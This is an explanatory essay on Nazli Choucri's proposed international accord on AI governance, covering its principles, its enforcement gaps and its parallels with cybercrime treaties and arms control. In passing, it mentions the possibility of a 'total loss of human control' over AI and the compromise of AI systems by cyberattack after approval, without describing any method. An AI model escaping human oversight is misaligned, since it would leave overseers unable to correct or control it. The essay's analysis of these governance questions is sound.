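# Nazli Choucri's Proposal for an International Accord on Artificial Intelligence

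## Who is Nazli Choucri, and why does she want an international agreement on AI?

The Artificial Intelligence International Accord (AIIA) is a proposed worldwide agreement on how governments, companies and individuals should develop and use artificial intelligence. Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drafted a framework for it in 2021. The Boston Global Forum, a think tank that former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis helped found, sponsored her work. The framework is an outline for later negotiation rather than a finished treaty.

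Choucri came to AI late in a long career. She studied at the American University in Cairo and took her doctorate at Stanford. According to her CV, she joined MIT as an assistant professor in 1969 and became a full professor in 1978. Her early work was on war. In *Nations in conflict*, Choucri and North (1975) modelled the rivalry of the great powers between 1870 and 1914 as a system of simultaneous equations. In the model, growing states expand, their interests collide, they spend more on arms and form alliances against one another, and violence follows. This spiral leads almost inevitably to war.

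The equations were based on a theory she developed with Robert North about "lateral pressure", the tendency of states, firms and other bodies to push their activities and influence beyond their own boundaries. *The Theory of Lateral Pressure* (Choucri and Agarwal, 2017) traces the theory's use from the causes of the First World War through greenhouse gas emissions to cyberspace. Firms also matter a good deal in her later writing about AI.

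In the early 1990s she began working on international agreements. She advised the secretary-general of the United Nations conference on environment and development from 1990 to 1992, then edited *Global accord* (1993), fifteen essays on how nations can jointly address ecological damage that crosses borders. She later turned to the internet. In *Cyberpolitics in international relations*, Choucri (2012) argued that cyberspace had moved from the background of politics into national security and the core decisions of states. In *Introducing Nazli Choucri*, an interview with the website Exploring Geopolitics, she said the next step for research was to study how cyberspace and international relations evolve together. She and the MIT computer scientist David Clark took up that subject in *International relations in the cyber age* (2019).

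The Boston Global Forum was founded in 2012. According to its sister organisation, the Michael Dukakis Institute, the founders were Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1988; the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson and John Quelch; and Nguyen Anh Tuan, the first editor-in-chief of the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking* (Weldon, 2025) traces the forum's AI programme, the AI World Society (AIWS), to a 2017 meeting in Dukakis's home. AIWS publishes principles and standards for the use of AI, and by 2025 it had expanded into finance, with schemes for digital assets and an initiative called AIWS Bank.

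Choucri holds office in the organisation that sponsors her draft. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Prof. Nazli Choucri* lists her as its cyber-politics director and as a member of the Forum's Board of Thinkers. In June 2018, she, Dukakis, Patterson and Nguyen announced a set of concepts they called AI-Government, according to the Wilson Center's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*. The written accounts of her speeches at the sponsoring organisation's events come from its own website.

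### The co-evolution dilemma

Choucri (2024) states the problem most briefly in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, a March commentary for the think tank New America. She starts with cyberspace, which has the internet at its core, and international relations, meaning the dealings of sovereign states. These two systems change constantly and depend on each other. Flows of data now matter as much to power between states as flows of goods do.

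She describes four ways in which the two systems shape each other. People in both systems share information, for example in the bodies that set internet standards. Their networks overlap, as when governments and firms cooperate on cybersecurity. A decision in one system narrows the choices in the other. Some structures also organise themselves, such as the geography of the internet's infrastructure.

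The dilemma arises because cyberspace changes faster than the tools of the state system, which were not designed for rapid and persistent change. States have responded by writing rules for cyberspace and adapting existing law to new situations, but Choucri judges that these efforts have not been enough.

Slow rule-making is harder to cope with because, Choucri argues, nobody has the standing to keep order in the meantime. Authority holds a political system together, and it rests on the legitimacy of the state and its institutions. Cyberspace has no central authority, and neither does the international system, because its members are sovereign. Linking the two therefore doesn't supply the authority that both lack.

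Large technology companies fill the vacuum by performing operations that states cannot, which gives them power over both systems. People come to treat their decisions as legitimate, although the companies answer to no one for them. For Choucri, the core of the dilemma is that the companies can then set rules and pursue private interests, which she says are "not the interests of the state or even of the market".

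Choucri's emphasis has changed since her 2019 book with Clark. The publisher's summary of that book stresses that digital tools let weak actors threaten strong ones, including traditional state powers. By 2024 she was worried about actors that were already strong. The word "unaccountable" is an exaggeration if taken literally, because technology companies face courts and regulators wherever they do business, and China, one of the cases in the book, tightly controls its part of the internet. The argument is strongest for relations between countries, where no court or regulator has final authority.

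Choucri expects AI to make the dilemma far worse because it is spreading so widely. With innovation under way in all parts of the world, she finds AI "more akin to household appliances than to critical infrastructure". A government could hardly list and inspect something in every home the way it can its power stations. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, add to the difficulty because they let lone inventors as well as organisations experiment almost without restriction.

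She calls the existing remedies, including a pause in AI development and regulation of particular applications or operations, "far from adequate". She does not explain why they fail, but her premises suggest an answer. A pause would temporarily slow one system without giving the other any new authority, and the gap would open again once the pause ended. A rule for one application would bind only those under the jurisdiction of the legislature that passed it, and it would not change the companies' position between states.

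Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, draws nearly the opposite lesson in the same collection, New America's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* (2024). She agrees that governments have failed to deal with digital disruption for 25 years, but she expects rules for narrow domains, such as criminal sentencing, vehicle safety or insurance settlements, to achieve more, and sooner, than "grand international bargains". She cites California, whose emissions standards became the de facto rule for the whole car industry, and thinks state laws on AI may spread the same way.

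The disagreement is about whether local rules could together achieve what a worldwide accord would. If so, an accord is a slow way to get a result the world may reach anyway. But local rules will fall short if companies can exploit the differences between jurisdictions. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, another contributor to the New America collection, gives Choucri some support here. She describes companies taking advantage of fragmented regulation to create their own standard-setting forums, which then become the real centre of industry governance. West wants effective national enforcement as well as global coordination, though, so her evidence does not count against national rules as such.

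At the very least, Choucri wants accountability and transparency. She wants the companies at the core of the dilemma to publish foundational protocols for both, covering all future development and deployment of AI, so that the public can review and assess them. This is a modest request compared with her diagnosis. The firms whose rule-making troubles her would still write the first draft of the rules, and the protocols would hardly affect a lone inventor with an open model. She concludes that AI is a global issue and needs to be handled as one, but she doesn't mention the accord she had drafted three years earlier.

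### The reasons she gave in 2021

Choucri's chapter in *Remaking the World* (2021), a book from the Forum, argues for an agreement mainly on the grounds that much about AI is unknown. People can already name some of the unknowns, but others have not occurred to anybody. She writes that innovation now interacts with "the potential for the total loss of human control".

She uses this stark phrase without describing how people would lose control or estimating how likely that is. Elsewhere in the chapter she says that machines have gone from carrying out human instructions to replicating, outperforming and transcending humans, and that people will sooner or later program something they regard as consciousness. These claims describe a trend, but she offers no argument that would persuade a reader who doubts that AI could escape human control.

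She says more about immediate dangers. She argues that without guidelines, careless use of AI puts people's wellbeing at risk and makes economic, political, social and criminal exploitation possible. In 2021 there were also "no authoritative modes and methods" for reviewing and regulating algorithms. This last reason is her most concrete, but also the most dated. By March 2024 the European Parliament was about to pass the AI Act, which Gordon LaForge, introducing the New America collection, called the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Act is European, though, so it doesn't provide the worldwide authority that Choucri found missing.

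Choucri also describes the co-evolution dilemma in the chapter, though not by that name. She says technology is outrunning regulation everywhere, most of all at the international level. She does not want regulators to match its pace, because rules that changed as fast as the technology would "create chaos". Governments do not control innovation in AI or its spread, and many of the big firms in computing and communications are larger than most countries. Experience has taught her that punishments do not work, and she asks of firms that size, "Whom to punish?" She therefore prefers consensus among governments, companies and citizens on principles broad enough to outlast particular products.

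She thought such a consensus was within reach, partly because countries had not yet settled into opposing camps. At least 20 of them had announced national AI strategies. The strategies all differed, but she found common themes, including research, skills and data standards, and saw these as a foundation for a global agreement. They may not be enough, because governments can all want more AI researchers without agreeing on any limit to what those researchers build. In the same passage, she also reports a shared belief that no country can compete without increasing its AI capacity, which gives countries a reason to race. In her own model of the years before 1914, the simultaneous expansion of several powers can lead to war.

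### What she said in November 2025

Choucri returned to the subject on 4 November 2025, at a Boston Global Forum conference at Harvard on standards for digital assets. The available text is the Forum's summary of her talk, *Governance, Security, and Alignment* (2025), and the Forum also lists a video. Only a few phrases in the summary are in quotation marks, so the headings and much of the vocabulary may be the Forum's rather than hers.

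Choucri began by distinguishing governing with AI from governing AI. Governments already use AI in their operations and in their dealings with citizens, and she thought this was moving fast and in many ways working. Governing AI is harder. Nearly everyone agrees that AI needs guardrails, but public and private bodies disagree about what these should be, how they would work and who should set them.

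Choucri thinks cybersecurity is the neglected part. People know something about how AI can help defend computer networks, but much less about how a cyberattack can compromise an AI system. This makes an agreement harder to design, because an intruder may alter a system after inspectors approve it, and the approval is then little evidence of how the system behaves.

She next cited recent MIT research on digital harms, which had surprised her by finding that automated processes cause more harm than human malice does. They amplify risks and generate distorted pictures of how people behave. The Forum's summary doesn't identify the study or give its figures, and a lot depends on how the researchers classified cases. For example, when an algorithm spreads a deliberate lie, the harm could be attributed to either the algorithm or the liar. The 2021 chapter focused mostly on undisciplined use and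 exploitation, which are things people do with AI. If the finding holds, the focus should shift toward automated processes, because rules against misuse would miss harm that nobody intended.

She then turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She said that ethics matters but is not sufficient, and that alignment remains the "soft spot" of AI development. If developers solved it, she said, "a major dilemma would be lifted".

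Four years earlier, Choucri had relied more on ethics. "Ethics-in-AI" was one of the principles in her *Remaking the World* chapter. She hoped to gather the precepts that all cultures share into a global ethical system for every phase of AI, and she wanted courses on AI innovation to cover ethics. As late as November 2023, in a speech that the Forum summarised in *Professor Nazli Choucri* (2023), she looked at the AI policies of around 74 countries and found that their common core raised questions of governance and ethics. By 2025 she had seen that agreement on ethics leaves a technical problem unsolved, because machines might not follow a code even if every government signed it.

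Aligning AI with human intentions still leaves a political problem, because people intend different things. A system that faithfully carries out a company's wishes is aligned with that company, and Choucri's 2024 complaint about private power would fully apply to it. States also have different aims. Choucri ended the talk by calling the geopolitics of AI "one of the greatest dilemmas now", but did not elaborate.

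### How the draft came about

Dukakis called for an accord before Choucri drafted hers, in an interview that the Associated Press ran on 10 August 2018 (AP's *Dukakis* (2018)). In the interview, he was concerned about governments' use of AI. At the time, AIWS was pressing the United Nations to pursue an international agreement that would limit AI to constructive purposes.

The Forum and the Michael Dukakis Institute formally took up the idea on 25 January 2021. Boston Global Forum's *Announcement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021) set three goals: a consensus on a framework, an alliance of democracies to support it, and a system for recording violations. In *Professor Nazli Choucri will present the Framework for AI International Accord* (2021), the Forum scheduled her to present version 1.0 of the framework on 28 April at a roundtable it was organising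 with the institute and United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities.

The chapter in *Remaking the World* came out the same year. On 9 July 2022, MIT's political science department issued Choucri's *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a working paper. Its abstract repeats the opening of the Forum chapter almost word for word and still uses the phrase "this chapter", which suggests that the paper is more a reissue under a new title than a second version.

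## What would the accord say, and how would it be enforced?

Choucri's 2021 chapter in *Remaking the World* is the main text of the accord, written mostly in short bullet points rather than treaty articles. She presented a second version to a conference that September, nearly identical except for a longer list of supporting bodies. That version is in the annexes to *Policy Lab Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021), by Boston Global Forum and Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers.

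### Logic and principles

Choucri explains the logic of the accord through four questions: what, why, who and how. The accord would support "a course of action that is inclusive and equitable", and it is meant to bring shared concerns into the open and find fair ways of managing threats. These answers to "what" and "why" are so general that few governments would object to them.

Choucri argues that the accord has to include individuals, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators, and analysts of ethics and responsibility, because she sees each group as a centre of power with its own rights and responsibilities. This is unusual because treaties are normally agreements between states, which then deal with their own companies and citizens. She writes of "signatory entities" rather than signatory states, but leaves open whether a company would sign the accord, vote on it or only give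 advice.

The answer to "how" is a set of principles:

- **Fairness and justice for all.** Everyone, public or private, should treat others fairly and can expect the same in return.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** People who make policies and decisions should answer for them, in private bodies as well as public ones.
- **Precaution.** Innovators should explore the unknown "with care and caution".
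- **Ethics in AI.** AI should follow the precepts that all cultures share.

Choucri announces "five basic principles" but lists only these four. The mismatch remains in the September version and in a later set of extracts, Choucri's *Framework for AI Global Accord*. "Five" is probably a slip, because Choucri (2020) had listed three principles, without ethics, in an article for United Nations Academic Impact, and none of the later versions contains a fifth. The Boston Global Forum corrected the number to four when it adapted the chapter for its *Shared Framework for Global Governance AI Assistants and ChatGPT* (2023).

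Precaution is the hardest of the four to define. The precautionary principle usually means taking care before anyone has proved harm, and governments have used it to justify restrictions. Choucri interprets it more mildly, saying that it supports innovation and "does not push for regulation". But she also says that all advances in AI must adhere to it, and a developer couldn't tell from this whether to hold back a product with unknown risks. Precaution adds little to ordinary good practice unless it can delay a release. For that, somebody would need the power to order the delay, and innovation would sometimes suffer.

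### The preamble and the design

The preamble has six premises. AI is advancing quickly, so innovation must follow the precautionary principle. The international community is committed to human rights, so it must prevent unrestrained uses of AI from causing harm anywhere. Rights come with responsibilities. Countries differ in their computing skills, so the world needs a common programme of education about AI. Because the international community is diverse, national authorities will carry out all the measures. Finally, a lack of guidelines could lead to chaos, exploitation and damage.

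The premise about national authorities affects enforcement the most. P. S. Raghavan, a former Indian ambassador to Russia, called it wise when he commented on the draft at the April 2021 roundtable. Raghavan (2021) argued in *Indian Ambassador Raghavan speaking at the AI International Accord Conference* that even democracies balance human rights, policing and security differently, and that prescriptive rules could disrupt the accord.

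Choucri proposes a "multi-stakeholder, consensus-based international agreement" on how people develop and use AI. The accord would balance influence and responsibility among governments, businesses, civil society and individuals, and respect national authority. She names the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the European Union's data-protection law as models.

Four tasks remain before this design can become a formal accord, and they are most of the hard parts of a treaty negotiation. Somebody has to review existing law for elements that an international framework could use, find ways to prevent abuse by governments and businesses, consolidate working norms for AI innovation, and build "response-systems" for violations.

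### Between unrestricted use and a total ban

Choucri looks for a middle course. She writes that the international community does not accept "unrestricted use" of AI, while a "total ban" may be unreasonable "at this point". That wording leaves room for a later ban, though she doesn't say what would justify one.

Nearly every possible policy lies between these extremes. One way to choose among them is to sort uses of AI by risk, as the European Commission had proposed a week before the roundtable. Stavros Lambrinidis, then the EU's ambassador to the United States, explains the proposal in *Remaking the World*. The proposal would ban a few practices, such as governments "scoring" their citizens, and put binding requirements on high-risk uses such as credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Choucri instead sorts her measures by who has to act.

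| Actor | Main measures in the draft |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Rights over data and the internet, to education about AI, to take part in debates on AI policy and to avoid "digital damages"; duties to avoid causing such damage, to take part in codes of digital ethics and to refrain from malware and misinformation |
| Governments | Put internationally adopted AI policies and norms into effect; educate all citizens; create incentives and directives for responsible use; protect intellectual property while keeping common information free |
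| States acting together | Support shared policies; protect human rights; develop common methods against misinformation; recognise the Social Contract for the AI Age; set up a worldwide alliance for digital governance |
| UN and other international organisations | Collect data; write guidelines for AI education; establish legal foundations for managing AI; convene willing parties to create international judicial systems for it |
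| Businesses | Enable independent audits; adopt common standards and data-ownership rules, with penalties for non-compliance; support "sanction-systems" |
| Civil society | Monitor governments and firms; enable cooperatives in which people voluntarily pool their data |

Choucri uses the word "required" for governments but only "expected" for businesses and the UN. This wording fits the way treaties mainly bind states, but it fits less well with her view that companies hold much of the power over AI.

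It would also be hard to check whether governments had carried out most of the measures. Almost any government could claim, for example, to have created incentives for responsible use. Independent audits are more promising because outsiders can find out whether an audit took place. But the draft has no rules on who the auditors would be, what they could inspect or what would count as failing.

Two of the tasks Choucri gives the UN look out of place. The UN would contribute to the UN Centennial initiative, which the Forum runs with United Nations Academic Impact, and reinforce AIWS City, a virtual city the Forum is planning. Governments negotiating a treaty would have little reason to keep a sponsor's projects in it.

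### The Social Contract for the AI Age

The accord is based on an earlier document that Choucri wrote with others. Seven people signed its first version, *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), in May 2020. The final text, *Social Contract for the AI Age* (AI World Society, 2020), came out that September with ten signatories, including Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who works at Google, and Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia.

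The signatories borrow the eighteenth-century idea of a social contract, an agreement among members of a society to cooperate for shared benefit. Their contract covers individuals, governments, businesses, civil society and, more unusually, AI assistants. They describe the assistants as an interface that helps people comply with standards, and they want communities of users to govern these assistants.

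The contract defines rights more specifically than the accord does. Choucri's draft of the accord mentions only "rights pertaining to data and the Internet", while the contract allows people to withhold their data from businesses and visit any website or news system without restriction. A government that censors the internet could accept the accord's wording, but the accord would also require it to recognise the contract. Such governments would refuse to join unless recognition committed them to very little.

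The signatories also call for a UN convention on AI, which would oblige governments and others to follow international rules, and for a specialised UN agency. Choucri includes neither in the accord. She doesn't explain whether the accord would become the convention, prepare the way for it or exist alongside it. The accord could reasonably leave inspections and disputes until later if it only prepared for the convention, but it would need to cover them if it became the convention.

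### The support system

Choucri adds a support system to put the accord into practice. It includes a code of ethics for developers and users, systems that monitor the AI performance of governments, companies and individuals, and certification for AI assistants. It also includes the Social Contract, with backing from the UN, governments and companies.

A multidisciplinary scientific committee would independently review innovations and issue directives for their safe use. It is the closest thing in the draft to a safety regulator, but Choucri doesn't say who would appoint its members, whether developers would have to submit their systems for review, or whether the directives would be binding.

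The last element is a World Alliance for Digital Governance, which would be "the global authority to enforce the emergent accord". In the September version, Choucri also proposes a Global Evaluation System to assess ethical issues, review how AI applications work in practice and develop legal mechanisms. Countries would first have to discuss how to build it. She also offers the record of AIWS as an initial "proof of concept".

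### The enforcement problem

In her chapter, Choucri never calls the accord legally binding, and she doesn't list any uses of AI that it would prohibit. Nguyen Anh Tuan, who edited *Remaking the World*, goes further than anything in her chapter when he writes in his introduction that the accord would "bind nations to constructive uses of AI and prohibit destructive uses".

Choucri's statements about enforcement are hard to reconcile. She places the accord in a tradition of consensus without force or formal regulation, leaves implementation to national authorities, and doesn't believe in punishments. But she wants a global authority, sanctions, and penalties for businesses. If a national authority refused to act, the global one would have to either overrule it or accept the refusal.

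The conflict may come partly from how she assembled the text. The enforcing authority goes back to the jointly written Social Contract, whose May 2020 version called for a "global power to enforce" it. Choucri included no such authority in the article she wrote alone later that year, although she expected companies and civil society organisations to face penalties. The 2021 chapter combines the joint document's enforcement machinery with her own preference for consensus. She kept the global authority in her later extracts, but left out the preamble, the measures for each actor and the remark about punishments.

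On the most charitable reading, Choucri wants consensus first and binding rules later. She calls consensus "often a necessary precursor" for managing change, and says the immediate next step is to build a base of support, which would lead to negotiations. On this reading, her remark about punishments warns against starting with them, when no single government can easily discipline a firm with worldwide reach. Penalties that many countries had agreed on in advance might work better, because the firm would have fewer places to escape them.

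This makes the draft coherent, but some problems remain. A government that joined because it kept control over implementation would need a reason to give up that control later, and Choucri doesn't supply one. Agreement on principles also wouldn't make the companies any less powerful. The first stage, which has no binding rules, could last until countries had settled into opposing camps.

Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, wanted binding rules from the start. The organisers had assigned him the subject of enforcement at the roundtable, according to the agenda in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence International Accord* (2021). In his remarks, also in *Remaking the World*, he recommended the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a model because it has binding rules, a court and a system for settling disputes. He thought governments with very different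 politics could agree on narrow technical rules, such as that an AI system must do what it is supposed to do.

Nemitz developed the argument in a paper for the September conference, which is included in the report by Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum. He wrote it on behalf of a sub-committee to which Choucri belonged, but signed it as his personal opinion. He counted more than 80 ethics codes for AI and noted that businesses worried about competitors who would not commit to voluntary ones. He also cited the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20 had adopted in 2019. If he is right, the world had already reached consensus without binding rules, and this had not produced legal certainty or fair competition, which is a serious objection to the charitable reading. His own plan has a drawback too, since governments that would endorse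 a principle may refuse to submit to a court.

Raghavan accepted that the accord might need sanctions but asked for a defined scope, objective conditions for triggering them, and a method for applying and lifting them. Choucri's draft has none of these. The Social Contract has a more concrete tool, which she left out of the accord. It would give companies incentives to do business only with companies and countries that uphold the contract. This could put pressure on outsiders without a world court, although AI World Society does not identify who would provide the incentives.

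The proposed enforcer has not gained any power either. At the September 2021 conference, the Forum and Club de Madrid set up a Global Alliance for Digital Governance, whose name and purpose closely match the body in Choucri's draft. Its tasks included contributing ideas for a mechanism with "enough power to enforce" a global law and accord, so the founders evidently did not think they had one yet. Boston Global Forum's *Global Law and Accord on Artificial Intelligence and Digital*, a later condensed version of the draft, drops the enforcing authority from the support system and describes the alliance as a network that "is not an organization".

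The remaining means of enforcement are monitoring and publicity. According to Boston Global Forum's *Monitoring Big Tech on the Standards of Social Contract* (2021), Choucri helped lead a project to collect data on how large technology companies met the contract's standards. Bad publicity can change a company's behaviour, and this approach is consistent with her doubts about punishment. But outside monitors can report only what they can see. Michael Dukakis Institute's *Calling for a Monitoring System to supervise abuses and violations* concedes that existing watchdogs such as Freedom House "lack formal authority", and that a new system would need proper staff and funding.

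### A hypothetical case

Suppose Countries A and B have both joined the accord. A company in Country A releases a model that recommends drug doses, and hospitals in Country B adopt it. The model makes a systematic error, and hundreds of patients suffer serious harm.

Before the release, the company should have followed the precautionary principle and enabled an independent audit. The scientific committee might have reviewed the model, but the draft sets no threshold of risk or capability above which a developer must submit a model, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for the committee's verdict. Country A's authorities were responsible for implementing the accord on their own territory. Country B had no right to inspect the company there, even though its own patients bore the risk.

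Even without an accord, Country B could investigate its hospitals after the harm and take whatever action its own law allowed against the company. The patients have a right to avoid "digital damages", but Choucri doesn't define the term or name a court that would hear their claim. She also doesn't divide responsibility between the company that built the model and the hospitals that relied on it.

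The accord would matter most if Country A refused to act, perhaps because the company was a large employer. Country B might turn to the "response-systems", but Choucri leaves those for later. Country B might also look for an international court, but the UN would convene only "willing" parties to design one, and Country A could stay away. The World Alliance is supposed to enforce the accord, yet the draft has no procedure for making a complaint, establishing the facts or reaching a decision. Even if the alliance found a violation, it would be unclear whether to penalise the company or Country A, how large the penalty should be and who would collect it.

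Country A's lawyers could also argue that the accord did not apply. Choucri doesn't say how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, or whether it covers models released before then. Her definition of AI, systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, would include the dosing model, but it would also include translation software, so it doesn't help decide which systems need close supervision.

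Nemitz's proposals would fill some of these gaps. He wanted mechanisms for reporting, joint decisions, dispute settlement and enforcement, including direct enforcement against companies under certain conditions. These would at least give Country B somewhere to take its complaint. The Boston Global Forum later recognised part of the problem too, listing among the themes of its early 2023 discussions a need for international agreements that clearly define liability and jurisdiction for ChatGPT and other AI assistants.

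## What does the proposal take from cyber governance and from arms control?

The accord takes its legal models from cyber governance, the rules and institutions that countries have built for computer networks. Its link to arms control is looser. In 2018 Choucri co-signed a call for a ban on AI weapons, but in her own draft three years later she included no such ban and only asked whether nuclear power might be a good precedent.

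### The Budapest Convention and the GDPR

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, in November 2001. Countries that join must make the same acts crimes, including breaking into computers, intercepting data and computer fraud. They must also give their police powers to obtain electronic evidence and must help with one another's investigations. Suppose a thief in one country uses a server in a second to empty a bank account in a third. Unless all three countries treat this as a crime and can share evidence quickly, police may be unable to pursue the case beyond their own borders.

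National police and courts enforce the convention, which fits Choucri's wish to leave implementation to national authorities. She explains her choice of the convention only briefly, writing in *Remaking the World* that it and a European Union "General Directive" contain policies to "protect the integrity of information". In her later extracts, she identifies the directive as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. She doesn't say which provisions of either she would copy.

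The GDPR suits Choucri's argument about companies because it applies to firms outside Europe that offer goods or services to people there, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters. But both of her models, the convention and the GDPR, rely on punishment, which she doubts works. The convention works through criminal law, and under the GDPR regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Her question about whom to punish even has a fairly good answer under the GDPR, which is any company that wants European customers.

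### What Choucri had found about cyber institutions

Nine years before the draft, Choucri was less hopeful about worldwide agreement. In *Lost in Cyberspace*, Choucri and Goldsmith (2012) blamed the lack of worldwide rules on rivalry among the major powers and disputes over principles. They counted 32 ratifications of the Budapest Convention, including that of the United States, and noted that China and Russia had not signed. Those two countries had offered the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional body, as a replacement. Russia was less concerned with crime than with "information war", meaning one state's attempts to undermine another's political and social system.

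They wrote that it would be futile to "expect consensus on the definition of the problems". Choucri's optimism about AI in 2021 is compatible with this if AI really was at an earlier stage than cyberspace had been. But the same countries would have to agree, and they still had their old disagreements.

*Institutions for Cyber Security* (Choucri, Madnick and Koepke, 2017) surveys the bodies that deal with threats to computer networks. It updates a 2013 study by Choucri, Madnick and Ferwerda, and both describe these institutions as "under construction". In the 2017 study, Choucri and her colleagues suspected that in cyberspace institutions come first and norms grow out of their work, but they didn't test this. Scholars tend to think that countries agree on norms before they build institutions. If Choucri and her colleagues were right, the accord has the order backwards, because it calls for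 agreement on principles before anything else.

The network of computer emergency response teams (CERTs) shows how an institution can grow without a treaty. These teams respond to attacks and warn others about weaknesses in software. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, with money from the US Defense Department's research agency, and was supposed to handle incidents itself. As the internet grew, there were too many incidents for one team to handle, so it gave up operational control and wrote guidelines for other teams. By 2016 there were more than 350 teams around the world.

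The network is useful but weak. The teams largely choose their own roles, and they can't shut down a criminal network or prosecute anyone. They also count incidents differently. Many have little money and no business reason to check their figures, and no central body collects or verifies the data.

Developers and governments could set up something similar for AI fairly quickly, for example to spread warnings about a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. But members of a voluntary network choose what to report. Choucri's draft asks the UN to collect data and civil society to monitor companies, and both would have the same problem without common definitions or a duty to report. Choucri and colleagues also describe American industry groups whose members share information about threats anonymously. The groups keep most of this information for members, who often pay for it, and the secrecy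 helps to maintain trust. Choucri wants AI companies to be open with the public, but firms in such groups may share a lot with one another and very little with anyone else.

The same study describes a precedent for including companies and civil society in the accord. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a pair of UN conferences in 2003 and 2005, only states made decisions, but anyone with a stake could join the deliberations. This practice dated from the UN environment conference that Choucri had advised. If the accord followed this model, companies could join the deliberations but could not vote.

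### Two cybercrime treaties

Membership of the Budapest Convention has grown since Choucri first counted it, from 48 ratifications by April 2016 to 82 on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The convention probably also influences countries outside it, since any country may use the text as a model law without joining. The Council of Europe estimates that by December 2025 some 134 countries, or 69% of the UN's members, had most of the convention's offences in their own law. Some might have passed such laws anyway, but the figure supports the guess of Choucri and colleagues that the convention's true value might be to "jump-start" national legislation.

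The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* explains that a country can join the Budapest Convention only after the existing parties agree to invite it. China is neither a party nor an observer, and it consistently backed Russia's efforts to get a separate treaty through the UN, according to EU Cyber Direct. Those efforts partly succeeded when the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. China, Russia, the EU and the United Kingdom were among those that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as Zagaris reported in *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025).

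Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that, as of 4 December, 96 countries had signed the convention but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed, so the two leading AI powers have no cybercrime treaty in common. Both already punish hacking and fraud at home, which made cybercrime an easier subject for a treaty than AI.

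The new convention also shows that governments can keep disputing a treaty's scope after agreeing on its text. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia had asked for a treaty against "extremism" and "subversion", got a narrower one about hacking and fraud, and plans to ratify it with reservations. Russia is now trying to broaden it through a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia's proposal covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and that China's would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI.

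Under Choucri's draft, states would develop common methods to "contain and combat misinformation", but the draft doesn't define misinformation. A government that jails its critics for spreading falsehoods could say it was carrying out the accord. Her commitment to human rights conflicts with that reading, but the draft has no body that could rule on it.

The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have all urged restraint. The British test is whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Choucri's draft would have trouble passing it because she leaves the review of existing law for later.

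Governments haven't settled the role of civil society groups either. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for the groups' participation in the convention's meetings, and Anjum and Abdalla say the dispute continues. It covers how long a group's accreditation should last and whether speakers may refer to particular countries. Choucri wants civil society to monitor governments, a considerably larger role than taking part in meetings.

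The Budapest Convention looks like the better model of the two treaties. It began with countries that largely agreed, and others copied its rules. But an accord on AI may be weakened more by countries that stay out. Two countries that cooperate against fraud both gain even if a third refuses to join, and the same is true for many harms from AI, such as unfair lending software. The "total loss of human control" that Choucri fears is different, because one developer in a country outside the accord might be enough to cause it.

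### The call for an AI Peace Treaty

Dukakis, Choucri and six others focused their international proposals on weapons in *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (April 2018). They called on the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to sign an agreement on the ethical development of AI that would prohibit autonomous AI weapons and allow AI development only for peaceful purposes. They also proposed working with the UN to call for an "AI Peace Treaty" similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. AI experts would announce that they would not work on any AI weapons.

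The report says that even one state or actor using AI maliciously could pose a significant threat. A G7 agreement would have bound seven countries, none of them China or Russia, so only the UN treaty could have dealt with that threat. Dukakis and colleagues do not define an autonomous weapon or explain how one government would check that another had none.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest on verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular substances, and international inspectors visit the stocks and factories that governments declare. An autonomous weapon may be an ordinary drone with different software. An update could let a human-piloted drone choose its own targets, and an inspector looking at it would see no change. Destroying a stockpile also achieves little when its owner can keep a copy of the software.

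Choucri gives no reason for leaving the weapons ban out of her 2021 chapter. She was one of eight signatories, so she may never have been the ban's main supporter.

### Deterrence and the question of precedent

Her earlier work on cyberspace gives some reason for caution about Cold War comparisons. Writing about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, Choucri and Goldsmith judged that Cold War strategies were "not easily portable" to cyberspace. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar capabilities, knew who their opponent was and feared escalation. Cyberspace has many actors of very unequal strength, and they can often hide their identity. When attacks overwhelmed the websites of Estonian banks and government agencies in 2007, some officials blamed Russia, but nobody proved that it was responsible.

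Deterrence differs from arms control, in which rivals agree to limit their weapons, but both depend on knowing who did what. The warning therefore applies to some AI dangers more than others. Criminals who misuse an open model are as hard to identify as hackers. The companies that train the largest models are much easier to find because they are few and need enormous data centres, and in that respect their training resembles a nuclear programme more than a cyberattack.

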